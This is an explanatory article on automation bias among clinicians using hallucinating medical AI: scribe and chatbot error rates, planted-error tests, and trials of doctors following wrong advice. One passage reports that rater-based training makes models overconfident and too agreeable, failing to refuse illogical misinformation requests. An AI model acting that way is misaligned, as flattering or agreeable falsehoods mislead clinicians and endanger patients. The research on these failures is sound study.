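# Automation bias and information cascades among clinicians who use medical AI that hallucinates

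## What do automation bias, hallucination and information cascade mean in medicine?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Clinicians showed it with computer readings of electrocardiograms and with prescribing alerts well before chatbots arrived. It matters more now that clinicians receive notes, summaries and advice drafted by large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge collections of text to generate new text. LLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent, plausible statements that are false. A clinician who accepts such a statement can pass it on through the patient's record or through advice to a colleague. If colleagues then follow it regardless of their own evidence, the result is an information cascade, a sequence of decisions in which the later ones add no new evidence.

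An invented case illustrates the three terms. A woman of 58 sees her family doctor about a painful left calf. He suspects a clot in a deep vein and plans to order an ultrasound scan. An ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, is running during the visit. Its draft contains the line "Ultrasound of left leg on Monday: no clot", but no scan took place. The draft also omits a ten-hour flight that the patient mentioned and that makes a clot more likely. The doctor, who is running forty minutes late, assumes the line is a result he had overlooked, drops the plan for a scan and signs the note. Two days later, a doctor at an urgent-care clinic finds the calf swollen and suspects a clot herself, but then she reads the note and writes "clot excluded, probable muscle strain". The following week, an orthopaedic surgeon also notices the swelling, sees that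 a clot is ruled out in both earlier entries, and prescribes exercises.

The scan is a hallucination. The family doctor makes a commission error when he acts on it, and an omission error when he forgets the flight because the draft does not mention it. His move from a correct suspicion to a wrong conclusion is a negative consultation. The urgent-care doctor and the surgeon each have a private signal, the evidence from their own examination, and set it aside in favour of the record.

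### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023), which discusses LLMs and infectious-disease consultation, recounts that autopilots did not end crashes, partly because their imperfect guidance made crews complacent and worsened their decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with pathology experts, credits the concept to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, gives the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people "use automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so under this definition a pilot who checks the instruments and then agrees with the autopilot shows no automation bias, even if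 both are wrong.

*Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, summarizes flight-simulator research in which crews who decided together were as subject to automation bias as people who decided alone. This matters in medicine because hospitals rely heavily on second readers. A second person adds little protection if both look at the same display and neither looks elsewhere. The comparison is loose, though, because a crew works together in real time, whereas clinicians often read one another's notes days apart.

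The problem reached hospitals with clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, alerts or interpretations. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) explains that earlier instruments such as laboratory analysers supply a value for the clinician to interpret, whereas decision support also supplies an interpretation, such as a suggested diagnosis or an estimate of risk, which directly enters the clinician's deliberation. Software that generates text can also write the sentences that go into the record. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, says the clinician changes from decision-maker to reviewer and becomes the "final filter" for what the AI produces. The agency adds that this arrangement assumes people review consistently, which they do not always do.

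### Commission errors and omission errors

A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. An omission error is failing to notice or act on something because the system did not mention it. Schwartz and colleagues give examples of both that they expect from LLMs in their own specialty. A clinician would make a commission error by following advice to start HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain in which early HIV treatment raises mortality. A clinician would make an omission error by leaving a central venous catheter, a line into a large vein, in a patient with a *Candida* infection of the blood because the advice did not mention removing it.

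The distinction matters in practice because reading the output carefully protects against only one of the two. A doctor who asks "which scan?" will catch the false scan, but the draft doesn't mention the flight at all. The doctor can recover it only by comparing the draft with something else, such as his memory of the visit or the patient herself. Verification means checking the output in this way, against the patient, the record or an independent source, before using it.

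An output of "normal" can lead to both errors at once, because it makes a claim and also implies that there is nothing left to look for. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

### Anchoring, complacency and reasonable trust

Automation bias has several close relatives, and studies do not always keep them apart.

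Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first figure or diagnosis one sees. Tversky and Kahneman, who introduced the idea in 1974, showed that people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The anchor can come from a referral letter, a senior colleague or a machine. Automation bias requires an automated source, and the person stops looking for other information. The two overlap when a machine shows a wrong figure and the clinician does not move far enough away from it, so Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on machine advice as a facet of automation bias.

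For numerical judgments there is a standard measure of the pull, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 50%. She has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way.

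Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly. AHRQ points out that it grows with the system's reliability, because people become less vigilant when errors are rare and miss the few that occur. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift.

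Automation bias is hardest to distinguish from reasonable trust. No doctor repeats the laboratory's potassium measurement by hand, and nobody calls that a bias. A clinician who relies on a tool that is usually right will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, and a single such case proves little about how she thinks. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. She cannot know in advance which outputs are right, but she can control how she uses the tool. Sánchez describes two ends of a continuum, without claiming to have observed two types of clinician. A clinician with calibrated reliance works out her own hypotheses first, weighs the system's answer alongside the other evidence, and checks further when the two conflict. A clinician with uncalibrated reliance starts from the system's answer and defers to it whenever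 she would have concluded something else.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines a commission error as following incorrect AI advice despite having contradictory clinical information. This is narrower than the usual definition, which covers any action on wrong advice. Errors are easier to count under the broad definition, because a researcher needs only the right answer and the clinician's decision. The narrow definition comes closer to what makes the error a bias, which is that the clinician had better evidence within reach. In the invented case, the family doctor could have opened the list of imaging results and found no scan there.

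### Negative consultation

Researchers can separate harmful influence from helpful influence if they record what the clinician thought before the advice arrived. That gives four situations.

| Clinician's first judgment | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The two agree and the correct judgment stands. | A clinician who holds firm has correctly overridden the advice. One who switches has undergone a negative consultation. |
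| Wrong | A clinician who switches has corrected an error. One who holds firm has lost the benefit of the tool. | The error stands, or another error replaces it. If the two agree, the clinician may feel confirmed. |

A negative consultation can occur only in the top right cell, where the clinician's first judgment was correct and the advice was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues follow a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues in measuring automation bias by counting negative consultations. This measure is useful because the clinician had already reached the right answer, so ignorance does not explain the error. The cause is less clear in the bottom right cell, where the clinician was wrong at first and received matching advice. Her final error may come from the advice, her own judgment or confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes.

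Reported rates of negative consultation depend heavily on the denominator. For example, a clinician might judge 100 cases and be right at first in 80 of them. If the AI is wrong in 10 of those 80 and she switches to its answer in 4, her rate is 4% of all cases but 40% of the 10 cases in which a negative consultation was possible.

The table also requires a first judgment. A pathologist who estimates a percentage before seeing the AI's figure has made one. A doctor who reads a scribe's draft at the end of a visit may never have put her own version into words, so the note she signs can't be compared with it. Omission errors are similarly difficult to count, because when an item is missing there is no advice to accept or reject. A count of negative consultations therefore measures one well-defined part of automation bias but doesn't cover much of the everyday work with generated text.

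### Hallucination and information cascade

Schwartz and colleagues define a hallucination as output that is fluent but factually incorrect or off-topic. They prefer the clinical word "confabulation", which doctors already use for confident false statements by patients. In medicine, the term must also cover statements that the patient's data do not support, such as a report of normal findings from an examination that nobody performed. How often LLMs hallucinate varies with the model and the task. Automation bias does not depend on hallucination, since a clinician can defer just as readily to an older program that misreads an electrocardiogram.

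The idea of an information cascade comes from economics. People decide one after another, each sees what earlier people decided, and at some point they follow the earlier decisions regardless of their own private information. Herding is a looser term for people converging by imitation, whether or not the strict conditions of a cascade hold.

The surgeon in the invented case shows how reasonable a cascade can seem to someone in it. He saw a swollen calf, but the record appeared to contain two opinions against a clot. The urgent-care doctor had actually taken her conclusion from the note, so both entries rested on one false line. If he had found nothing unusual in the calf and repeated the record, the error would still have spread, but he would have had no contrary evidence of his own to set aside.

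### Where clinicians meet generated output

Clinicians now see AI output in chatbots that answer medical questions, ambient scribes, draft replies to patients' messages, summaries of long charts and software that reads images. How easily they can check it depends on the setting. A radiologist can compare the software's reading with the image, and a doctor can compare a scribe's draft with her memory of the visit until that memory fades. But a doctor usually opens a chart summary to avoid reading the whole chart, which is the only source that would expose a mistake in the summary.

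In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body of US physicians, 81% of physicians said they use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. Nearly 1,700 doctors responded, according to O'Reilly (2026), *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. Among them, 39% use it to summarise research and standards of care, 28% to generate chart summaries, 19% to draft replies to patients and 17% to assist with diagnosis. The increase is more certain than the exact percentage. The trade outlet TechTarget gives 72% of 2,051 physicians for the same survey, and all these figures are self-reported. In the previous survey, many physicians were unsure whether they used AI tools at all, according to the AMA's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025).

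Usage logs avoid that weakness. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital examined queries to OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions, and published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that three of the study's co-authors work for the company, and that about 70% of surgeons' queries dealt with non-surgical topics. So clinicians often use the platform in areas where they know less and a wrong answer is harder for them to recognise.

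A false output can pass from an AI tool to a clinician, and from that clinician to colleagues. The clinician who reads it either catches the error or accepts it. If the clinician accepts it, colleagues may then read it under the clinician's signature, with nothing to show that software wrote it. A popular platform can also give the same error to several clinicians directly. Two doctors who seem to agree independently may both have asked the same tool and received the same error, which is called a shared AI signal. Researchers have tested how errors pass from AI to clinicians in experiments that give clinicians wrong advice and count how many follow it. The evidence on how errors then pass to colleagues is mostly indirect, and comes from studies of medical records, studies of physicians who imitate one another, and formal models.

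## What does medical AI get wrong, and why are its errors hard to notice?

A clinician's chance of catching an AI error depends partly on what she needs to check it. She can check some claims from memory, but others require a guideline, a literature search or another look at the patient. The table sorts errors by what she needs. In its examples, which continue the invented case of the painful calf, the family doctor has also asked a chatbot about it.

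| Error | Example | What the reader needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact about the patient | The draft note reports an ultrasound scan that nobody performed. | Memory of the visit, the list of imaging results, or the patient |
| Omitted fact | The draft leaves out the ten-hour flight. | An account of the visit that does not come from the draft |
| False medical claim | The chatbot states that long flights do not raise the risk of a clot. | Medical knowledge or a guideline |
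| Fabricated reference | The chatbot supports this claim with a trial that does not exist. | A search for the trial |
| Plausible reasoning to a wrong diagnosis | From true statements about the pain and swelling, the chatbot argues for a muscle strain. | A separate assessment of the same findings |

AI scribes invent and omit facts in ordinary use. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes and found that two of them wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. During one call the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note included an examination section describing the patient's rash. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes similar errors reported by physicians at the University of California, Davis. One draft wrongly stated that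 the patient had diabetes, and another left out the patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication. A third listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. This last error may be especially easy to miss because the physician heard someone mention the drug.

A reference can mislead even if it exists. In 2023, Schwartz and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check the plan for cryptococcal meningitis that an older model, GPT-3.5, had written. GPT-4 approved the plan, including the dangerously early HIV treatment, and cited a World Health Organization guideline in support. The guideline is real, but it strongly recommends against starting HIV treatment early. A doctor who only confirmed that the guideline existed would have been falsely reassured. She would have had to read the relevant passage to notice the error.

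Checking a model's argument step by step can also miss errors. Many models print a chain of reasoning before their answer, but *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* points out that a clinician cannot tell whether the chain describes how the model reached its answer or is a justification generated afterwards. Even if every step is true, the argument may leave out a finding that would overturn its conclusion.

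### How a language model comes to write something false

An LLM generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes how likely each possible token is to come next given the preceding text, selects one, and repeats. No step checks whether the text is true. Likely text is usually true, because the model learned from a great deal of sensible text, but sometimes it is false. For example, clinic notes very often contain an examination section, which may be why AI scribes generate one after a telephone call, where no physical examination was possible. A wrong token also changes which tokens are likely to follow. According to *Critique of impure reason*, a review of how medical LLMs reason, the error can then grow quickly unless the model can backtrack.

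Training also contributes to errors. Models learn from text that contains mistakes and contradictions, as *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* explains, and many do not check their output against any source. Schwartz and colleagues describe a later stage of training in which people rate the model's answers. Raters tend to like helpful, confident answers, so this stage can make models sound confident where a careful doctor would express doubt. It may also make models too agreeable. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested requests for medical misinformation about drugs and found that models do not reliably refuse illogical requests, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the flaw.

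Scribes have an additional weak point because they work in two stages. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, and an LLM turns the transcript into a note. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) explains that errors from the first stage compound in the second. If the software mishears a dose, the LLM receives the wrong dose as if someone had said it. The LLM also has to discard most of the conversation, and *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, observes that deciding what a note can safely leave out takes clinical judgment.

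Many clinical tools try to reduce errors through retrieval, in which software searches guidelines and articles and gives the model relevant passages to answer from. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that search reduced hallucination in the models of early 2025 but left a non-trivial amount. Retrieval helped less when a model had difficulty reconciling the passages with what it had learned in training. The search can also return the wrong passage, or the model can misstate the right one. Guidelines and articles also don't contain facts about the individual patient, such as a ten-hour flight.

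### Error rates for scribes and summaries

Taylor and colleagues studied an AI scribe that 31 volunteer physicians used in July and August 2024. The physicians checked 356 of the scribe's drafts for their own visits, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information from the visit that the scribe had garbled or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the drafts, at least one error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. The physicians counted as an omission anything they would have included without the AI, so the count depends on each physician's habits. It also depends on memory, since nobody compared the drafts with a recording.

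Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, none involving real patients, through three scribes and compared the resulting 565 notes with the transcripts. They collected most of the notes in August 2026. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Access to a patient record, which the scribes lacked, might have prevented some invented names and dates. Without those errors, the figure falls to 24.8%. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12, so most of the errors found appear to be genuine. These checks did not measure how many errors the models missed.

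Notes written by people contain errors too. In a scribe vendor's comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers marked hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. A study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* had 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians write notes from recordings of the same five visits. Thirty raters, who did not know the source of each note, scored the human notes higher for every visit, according to RT Magazine's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes*.

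Summaries of charts and hospital stays are harder to score because they have to be checked against the patient's whole record. Software can help with some of this checking. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which an AI checker with access to the record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated hospital summaries. That figure measures the checker's performance, not the summaries' accuracy, and it doesn't cover information the summaries left out. Physicians also miss some errors when they review discharge summaries.

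### Error rates for clinical advice

The most detailed test of medical AI's advice is NOHARM, a benchmark that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues introduced in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and later extended to 2026 models. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary-care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians independently rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. An AI's answer makes an omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and a harmful recommendation if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

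Wu and colleagues studied 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Depending on the system, following its advice as written could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst system's advice.

The omission count needs some caution because an AI system graded the answers and often scored an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without prompting. The rates therefore describe what could happen if a clinician treated the answer as complete, but many clinicians would add to it.

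The four retrieval tools had the lowest error rates in NOHARM. But EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports on another study in which general models ranked ahead of specialised medical tools. OpenEvidence, whose tool was among those ranked lower, called the data "contaminated" and objected that part of the test set was not public. It is therefore unclear whether retrieval tools outperform the best general models.

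Results also vary with the product and the task. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer assistant, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of true emergencies. In the paper's own test, OpenEvidence, which is built for physicians, erred towards caution.

### Tests with planted false details

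Some researchers put an error in the question and observe whether the model repeats it. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across six models and several settings. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words made no significant difference, which suggests that random sampling alone does not explain the errors.

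*New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), by Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, reports a similar test in which GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. A single protective prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. A later study tested 20 models and included real discharge notes. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports that the models' safeguards could not reliably separate true claims from invented ones in familiar clinical language. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*.

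*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classes the six-model test as one that does not mimic real use, because the researchers misrepresented the facts on purpose. That is a good reason not to read 65% as the error rate of everyday advice. But false details also enter prompts by accident. If the surgeon in the calf case had pasted the earlier notes into a chatbot, he would have unknowingly included a false scan in the prompt.

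### Why the rates cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line these percentages up and conclude that one tool is safer than another. The first obstacle is the unit of counting. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a hallucination rate of 1.47% for a scribe, which looks far better than the 11.5% at Davis. But the 1.47% refers to sentences, and the 11.5% refers to whole notes. If each sentence in a 20-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that the note contains at least one is

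1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. Real errors probably cluster in some notes, which would lower the figure, but the apparent advantage could still disappear or reverse.

The reviewer's standard can affect the measured error rate more than the unit does. Fox and colleagues had one AI reviewer check the same 1,295 suspected errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were counted as containing an error, depending on the standard. The earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compared with their own did not measure how much their human reviewers' standards affected the results.

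A model can hallucinate in most of its answers even when few of those answers contain an error that could change treatment. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontics questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, in May and June 2026. The models had no access to retrieval, and 45 of the questions contained something invented. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained at least one hallucination, but only 13.0% contained one that the authors classified as able to change treatment. Most of the difference came from references that the authors could not verify. The models' rates ranged from 73% to 100% for hallucinations of any kind, but only from 10% to 16% for those that could change treatment, and no two models differed reliably on the and latter measure. A buyer who compared the models by their total rates would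 therefore mostly be comparing the quality of their citations.

Results for a single model can differ widely between tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 hallucinated on 1.6% of medical questions when it took longer to reason, according to ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?*, but the figure was 65% in the planted-detail test. These figures don't conflict, because the two tests asked the model to do different things.

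### Why generated errors are hard to notice

Older decision support tended to fail in ways that clinicians could learn. A prescribing alert applies a fixed rule, so a badly written rule produces the same inappropriate warning every time. Doctors soon learn to recognise that warning, though they may then ignore it too readily. Errors in generated text have fewer patterns to learn. When Wu and colleagues changed case details that should not have affected the advice, every model performed worse. A clinician who receives a good answer about one patient therefore can't assume that the tool will do equally well with a similar patient.

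Some generated errors are obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch AI scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or plant care. The paper also reports finding the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about a history of cancer. This error is much harder to catch because the line is grammatical, fits the patient, and might well have been written by an oncologist. Readers often take fluent medical language as a sign that the writer knows the subject. That is reasonable with human colleagues, who usually need training to write that way, but an LLM writes false sentences as fluently as true ones.

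Correct text around an error helps to hide it. When a draft gives the patient's age, complaint and medicines correctly, the next line looks trustworthy too. A doctor who checks three lines and finds them right may trust the fourth without checking it.

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because there is no line for the clinician to doubt. Wu and colleagues write that a trusted answer that is incomplete "looks identical to one that is comprehensive". The clinician can search her memory for what is missing, but that is part of the work the scribe was meant to save, and using the scribe may also weaken her memory. AHRQ warns that clinicians who use scribes may recall less about their patients than if they had written the notes themselves, because people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it (the generation effect).

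Serious errors are even harder to notice when they are rare. Suppose that one note in 100 contains a serious error, which is well below the 5.3% at Davis. A clinician who signs 20 notes a day, five days a week, will meet one such error a week on average, and none on about four days out of five. She has a 60% chance of getting through her first 50 notes, two and a half days' work, without a serious error, so a trial of a few days could easily persuade her that the tool is safe. If she spends an extra minute checking each note, she will spend an average of 100 minutes checking for each serious error she has a chance to find.

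A clinician who encounters about one serious error a week will see about 46 in a year of 46 working weeks. Even if she catches nine out of ten, four or five will enter the record under her signature each year, or about 920 across an organisation with 200 such clinicians. She may never hear about the ones she missed, so she gets little feedback to improve her checking. Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice usually do so in far more than one in 100 cases, so participants may be more alert than a doctor at the end of an ordinary week.

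## How often do clinicians follow advice that is wrong?

In experiments, wrong advice usually makes clinicians less accurate, but estimates of how often they follow it range from 6% of cases to more than half. Some of this variation comes from differences between tasks and between clinicians, and much of it comes from what the researchers chose as a comparison.

Suppose a radiologist reads 70% of mammograms correctly on her own, 80% with right suggestions and 50% with wrong ones. Her accuracy with wrong suggestions is 20 percentage points lower than when she reads alone, and 30 points lower than with right suggestions. The second gap is larger because it includes the 10 points she gains from right suggestions. Some of the best-known experiments report only this larger gap. The rate of negative consultations is how often she gives up a correct first judgment, and neither gap measures that.

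### Prescribing software and electrocardiograms

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed the older evidence in *Automation bias*, keeping 74 of the 13,821 papers they retrieved from several research fields. In one study they describe, by Friedman and colleagues, clinicians gave up a correct decision in favour of wrong advice in 6% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so the rate must be higher among cases where the clinician was right at first and the advice was wrong.

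The review's other well-known result comes from a meta-analysis of four studies, in which wrong decision support raised the risk of a commission error by 26% compared with no decision support. Later papers credit this figure to more than one review, but it comes from this meta-analysis. The increase is relative, so if clinicians without software decide wrongly in 20 of 100 cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

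In three of the four studies the clinicians had only one task. These results are evidence that automation bias can arise without multitasking, contrary to what many researchers who study how people work with machines had thought. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found omission errors as well as commission errors among people who prescribed with the help of faulty software.

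There are fewer figures from the treatment of actual patients. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

### Suggestions on medical images

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the most widely cited experiment on automation bias in radiology, which Sánchez appraises in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which sorts mammograms by how strongly they suggest cancer. The researchers wrote a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed was the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

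| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These are very large drops, and even the most experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But the drops are measured against readings with correct suggestions, so they include the loss of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. A wrong category does not always lead to a wrong decision about the patient, because some neighbouring categories lead to the same next step. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. The study shows that radiologists at every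 level of experience are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but its percentages should not be applied to a screening clinic.

In a smaller eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations. The study gives a cleaner measure of harm because the same people read the images with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This is a clear example of an omission error, because the AI made no false statement about these images and only left the cancers unmarked. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers had deliberately filled the image set with AI errors.

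In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians recognize the errors of a systematically biased model, meaning one whose errors follow a pattern. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy from its baseline to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when the model also displayed an explanation of its prediction, but the 2.2-point improvement was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a safeguard against flawed AI.

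None of these imaging results shows how many people changed a right answer to a wrong one. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, comes closer because it recorded 50 general practitioners' diagnoses and management plans for skin lesions twice, first unaided and then with information that supposedly came from an AI. For everyday cases with correct information, correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. With incorrect information, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct management plans by 29.

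A lower limit for negative consultations follows from the fall of 24 points:

final correct answers = first correct answers − changes from right to wrong + changes from wrong to right

A drop of 24 correct answers in 100 means that at least 24 went from right to wrong. The number of these negative consultations was higher if some doctors also moved from wrong to right. The 6% from Friedman and colleagues is consistent with this because it is a share of all cases, not only those with wrong information.

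### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

Advice from an LLM usually comes with an argument, unlike a category or a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from Pakistan, tested how well 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy resisted such advice when it was wrong. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output.

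Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional reference sources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for 22 randomly chosen physicians and, for the other 22, planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. According to MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, the errors were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor, and the vignettes came in random order so that physicians would not spot a pattern. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

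*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored an average of 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with a flawed set. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

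These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained a planted error. If the other three were unaffected, the whole loss fell on half of the cases, and the average loss on each flawed case was

14.0 × 6 ÷ 3 = 28 points

The same calculation turns the 18.3 points for first-choice diagnoses into about 37. The headline figure therefore probably understates how much a planted error hurt performance on the case that contained it. But the 28-point estimate is inferred from the published average and assumes that the planted errors did not affect performance on the other cases. A physician who noticed one error might have begun to distrust correct recommendations too and done worse on those cases, which would put the loss on the cases with errors below 28 points. If suspicion instead made her more careful and improved her performance on the cases with correct recommendations, the loss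 on the cases with errors would be above 28.

Only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for practising doctors. The planted errors could not mislead participants who never read them, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger than the group average. If that 70% accounted for the whole loss on the flawed cases, their average loss would be 40 points. This is a rough upper figure because it adds a second assumption to the first.

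The trial has the same difficulty as the mammogram experiment because its comparison group had correct advice available, and it is disputed how much of the drop was automation bias. The 20-hour training course did not prevent the drop, but Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The sample was small, and the results cover 44 participants although the registration lists an enrolment of 50.

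### Separating influence from coincidence

A doctor may give the same wrong diagnosis as the software without having followed it, because hard cases mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an assistant based on GPT-4o followed the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses. In the other 120, the researchers still generated the assistant's suggestions but did not show them to the doctor.

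They then checked whether the doctor's first diagnosis matched a suggestion the assistant had rated highly likely. The paper gives the number of matches for right and wrong suggestions. For right suggestions, the totals below are the total number of consultations minus those with a wrong suggestion.

| The assistant's suggestion | Doctor saw it: first diagnosis matched | Doctor did not see it: first diagnosis matched |
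|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 19 of 47 (40.4%) |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 47 of 73 (64.4%) |

The 56.9% probably includes doctors who would have reached the same wrong diagnosis without the advice, since 40.4% did so without seeing it. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway, and the display accounts for about eight. Chance could explain the difference between the groups, which was 17.0 points after adjustment, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8.

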